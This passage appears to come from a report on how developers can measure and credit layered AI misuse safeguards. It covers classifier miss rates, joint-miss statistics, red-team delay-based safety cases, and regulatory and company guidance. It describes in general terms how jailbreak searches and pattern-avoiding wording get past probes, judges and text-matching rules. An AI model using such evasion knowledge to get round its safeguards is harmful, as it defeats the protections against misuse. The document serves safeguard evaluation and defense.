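Alotaibi and Ahmed's results show that accuracy on ordinary prompts isn't enough to justify giving a classifier credit. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt, their middle-layer probe scored the harmful one higher 93% of the time, but it blocked none of the prompts that a search had worded to bring its score into the range for harmless prompts. Their probe guarded an older, weaker model, so Anthropic's may do better.

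The text-matching rules nearly earned separate credit in Yang's main test but did much worse on risky commands collected by another team. With reviews counted as misses, the rules missed 431 of the 558 commands and one of the judges missed 336. Those misses total 767, which is 209 more than the number of commands, so both must have missed at least 209 of the same ones. The rules therefore missed at least 62% of the commands that judge missed, and the same calculation gives a higher minimum for the other two judges.

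The number of judges already in the stack also matters. In the main test, 5 actions got past all four judges and the rules caught 3 of them, a conditional miss rate of 40%. If reviews count as misses, 19 actions got past the judges and the rules caught 17, a conditional miss rate of about 11%. The 40% figure is based on only 5 actions, which is too few for a firm conclusion. A developer should count a review as a catch only if, in use, the action waits for the reviewer.

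Yang also warns that someone familiar with the rules could word a dangerous action to avoid every pattern on the list. Against such an attacker, the list would earn no credit.

### Evidence that would support a claim

A developer who wants more than one credit needs a test in which every classifier scores every attempt, even after another classifier has decided to block it. Logs from ordinary use aren't enough, because an attempt that the input classifier blocks never reaches the others. With the test results, anyone can calculate the joint miss rate for any combination or order of classifiers.

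The classifiers should also be tested under the conditions in which the product runs them. In one of Yang's collections, the judge recorded as Claude Opus 4.8 missed 48 dangerous actions. In another, with the same recorded version but different conditions, it missed 72. A credit based on the first collection could be too generous for a product whose conditions are closer to those of the second.

Test material can also give away the answer. A DeepSeek judge missed 5 dangerous actions in the cloud collection when it saw only the actions. It missed none when Yang also showed it the descriptions that people had written for the test set. Real attackers don't provide such descriptions, so a developer has to remove clues like these before measuring misses.

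The test also needs a control with the classifiers switched off, so that no classifier gets credit for blocking prompts that the model would have refused anyway. If the risk calculation already includes the model's refusals, the classifiers should get credit only for blocking attempts that get past those refusals.

People who know which safeguards are in place should then attack the assembled stack with several methods. Attacking one classifier at a time can make a stack look stronger than it is, as it did with Alotaibi and Ahmed's.

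Finally, switching off each layer in turn shows which ones the stack depends on. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack, removing the guard model eliminated most of the protection against the larger search.

Switching off one layer at a time can understate the value of duplicate classifiers. If two classifiers catch the same attempts, removing either makes no difference, but removing both could let those attempts through. The developer should therefore also switch off groups of classifiers that share a policy, base model or data source. The attackers need to search for new prompts against each reduced stack, because prompts prepared against the full stack may not exploit the gap left by the missing layers.

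### How many attempts are enough?

A test with no joint misses doesn't show that the joint miss rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no joint misses in n independent attempts is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

If n attempts produce no joint miss, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is no higher than 3/n for attempts of the kind tested. With 300 attempts, the bound is 1%. A bound of 0.1% needs about 3,000 attempts, and a bound of 0.01% needs about 30,000.

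A stack's true joint miss rate must be well below the claimed rate for it to pass such a test reliably. If the true rate is 0.05%, half the claimed 0.1%, the chance of at least one joint miss in 3,000 attempts is still 78%. One joint miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need about 4,700 attempts in total, with no further misses, to support the same claim.

The tenfold test requires fewer cases, but all of them must be attempts that the earlier classifiers missed. If the next classifier catches all of 29 such attempts, the developer can be 95% confident that its conditional miss rate is at most 10%. The same confidence requires 46 attempts if it misses one, and about 103 if it misses five. The text-matching rules missed 7 of the 59 actions that got past Opus (about 12%), so they would need a lower miss rate in a larger test to qualify for a credit.

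Collecting the cases becomes harder as classifiers improve. To get 29 attempts that the first classifier misses, a developer needs about 290 attempts if the classifier misses 10% of them, and about 2,900 if it misses 1%. Red-teamers can find misses faster by searching for them, but those misses will reflect the methods the red-teamers used. A classifier that catches 29 variants of one jailbreak may miss a different jailbreak.

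Repeated material creates the same problem for the 3/n bound. Three thousand rewordings of ten jailbreaks provide much less evidence than 3,000 attempts that differ in method, topic and language. An automated search produces prompts that resemble each other because it builds each new prompt from earlier ones. The developer should therefore count independent searches, or distinct methods, as well as prompts.

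Even with varied attempts, the bound is a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who keeps changing her approach. The time skilled people need to beat the stack is a better measure, and the most detailed published method for crediting misuse safeguards uses that time instead of a miss rate.

### Measuring delay in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes two kinds for misuse. A developer can argue that the model can't provide dangerous help (an inability safety case) or that safeguards prevent people from getting that help (a control safety case). The developer needs to claim credit for classifiers only in a control safety case.

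*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* works through a control case for a hypothetical developer. The lead authors are Joshua Clymer, Jonah Weinbaum and Robert Kirk, and the UK government's AI Security Institute contributed. The developer trains the model to refuse, runs input and output classifiers, checks users' identities, bans suspicious accounts, pays for reports of jailbreaks, and updates the model and classifiers daily.

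The developer hires a red team to try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and records how many requests each red-teamer gets answered and how long each spends evading the safeguards. The red-teamers face the refusals and classifiers together, so the time already reflects any overlap between them. The developer doesn't assign separate factors to the input and output classifiers.

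Let r be the number of harmful requests that a person wants answered, Q the number she could make per day without safeguards, and E(r) the extra time she needs to get r requests past them. With safeguards, the same amount of help takes

r/Q + E(r)

days instead of r/Q. Suppose someone would make 5 requests a day and needs 100 answers. Without safeguards, this takes 20 days. If the red-team results suggest that evading the safeguards 100 times takes another 30 days, she now needs 50 days to reach the same chance of success.

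The delay reduces risk only if some people give up. The developer therefore asks experts how many people would attempt the harm each year, how long they would persist and how much damage a success would cause. She combines the answers as

annual risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts, D is the expected damage from each success, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend. If 40% of people would spend 20 days but only 5% would spend 50, an eighth as many would reach the 100th answer. In a risk calculation based on whole factors of ten, the safeguards would get no credit, but the time-based method counts the full eightfold reduction at that point.

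Account bans are the only safeguard in the example that the developer measures separately. Banning red-teamers during the test would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks, so the developer just tells them when they would have been banned. For each of these bans, the developer then adds the time that a separate team needed to get around the identity checks. If a red-teamer spends 40 hours on jailbreaks and would have been banned three times, and getting around the checks takes 10 hours each time, the total is 70 hours.

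Adding time for bans in this way is safer than multiplying their miss rate by that of the classifiers. Bans depend on suspicious requests being noticed, so a jailbreak that no classifier flags may cause no bans, and the developer then adds no time. The ban count comes from the same session as the jailbreaks, which preserves the link between the two.

The safety case also considers what happens if somebody publishes a jailbreak that works on nearly every request. The developer simulates the model suddenly behaving as if it had no safeguards. In the example, the risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level, so a promise to respond within one month is enough. This resembles the nuclear practice of assuming that similar protection systems fail together, because it gives the classifiers no credit once the jailbreak appears.

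The paper calls its calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and a developer could get a reassuring answer by overestimating how easily attackers give up. The method is also hard to apply to harms that need only a few answers or happen within days, because E(r) may be small and the developer may have no time to respond. The method doesn't assume that classifiers fail independently, but it requires good estimates of how persistent attackers are.

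### Current guidance and company reports

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers state what their safeguards must achieve, list those safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessments and then decide whether all this is sufficient. It lets developers use red-teaming evidence on "either all safeguards combined or individual components", and recommends that third parties gather or assess some of the evidence.

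The AI Security Institute's later post, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, explains that testing all the safeguards at once is often impractical, so developers can test components separately and combine the results. Combining results is reasonable for account bans and classifiers when a developer records how they interact, as in the example safety case. It would be much riskier for two classifiers tested on different attacks, because nobody could calculate how often both miss the same attack. Neither post gives a numerical rule for crediting layers, so a developer who follows this guidance should explain how it combined the separate results.

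The principles also sort safeguards into three groups: those that stop harmful behaviour in the system, those that keep attackers from gaining access, and those that maintain protection over time. These groups are a sensible place to start when deciding which layers might deserve separate credit. Two classifiers both belong to the first group, and an identity check belongs to the second. Being in different groups doesn't prove that layers are independent, though, since one stolen account might get an attacker past the identity check and also make her requests look trustworthy.

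Industry bodies haven't settled the question either. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) makes no claim about the ideal combination of safeguards because measuring their resistance to new attacks is still an active area of research. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective. It says current evaluations mostly cover safeguards around the model, not the whole stack, which also includes access controls and monitoring after release.

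GovAI proposes combining results for different parts of the stack into overall "safeguard levels". Evaluators would judge each major way of offering a model separately, since vetted researchers and ordinary users may face different safeguards. The levels would make companies easier to compare, but any formula for them would need to account for overlap between safeguards. Otherwise, a company could raise its level by adding a second classifier that misses the same attacks as the first.

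In their 2026 reports, Anthropic and OpenAI tend to assess closely connected classifiers as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues had red-teamers attack the complete exchange-classifier system, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gives end-to-end results for its misuse monitor. Both approaches suit systems in which one stage determines what the next one receives.

The companies count safeguards as separate layers when the safeguards differ more. Anthropic lists its real-time classifiers separately from safeguards such as offline monitoring, and OpenAI lists the model's refusals separately from its misuse monitor. These lists are useful, but they aren't evidence that the safeguards' effects can be multiplied. To justify separate credit for its monitor, for example, OpenAI would need to show that the monitor misses at most 10% of the harmful answers that get past the model's refusals.

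AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reviewed four companies' protections against biological misuse. It concluded that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published reasonable plans based on classifiers and decent evidence of their robustness, though not full safety cases. A company could let outsiders check the credit it claims, without revealing the attacks, by publishing how many attacks got past each classifier and how many of those got past the next one.
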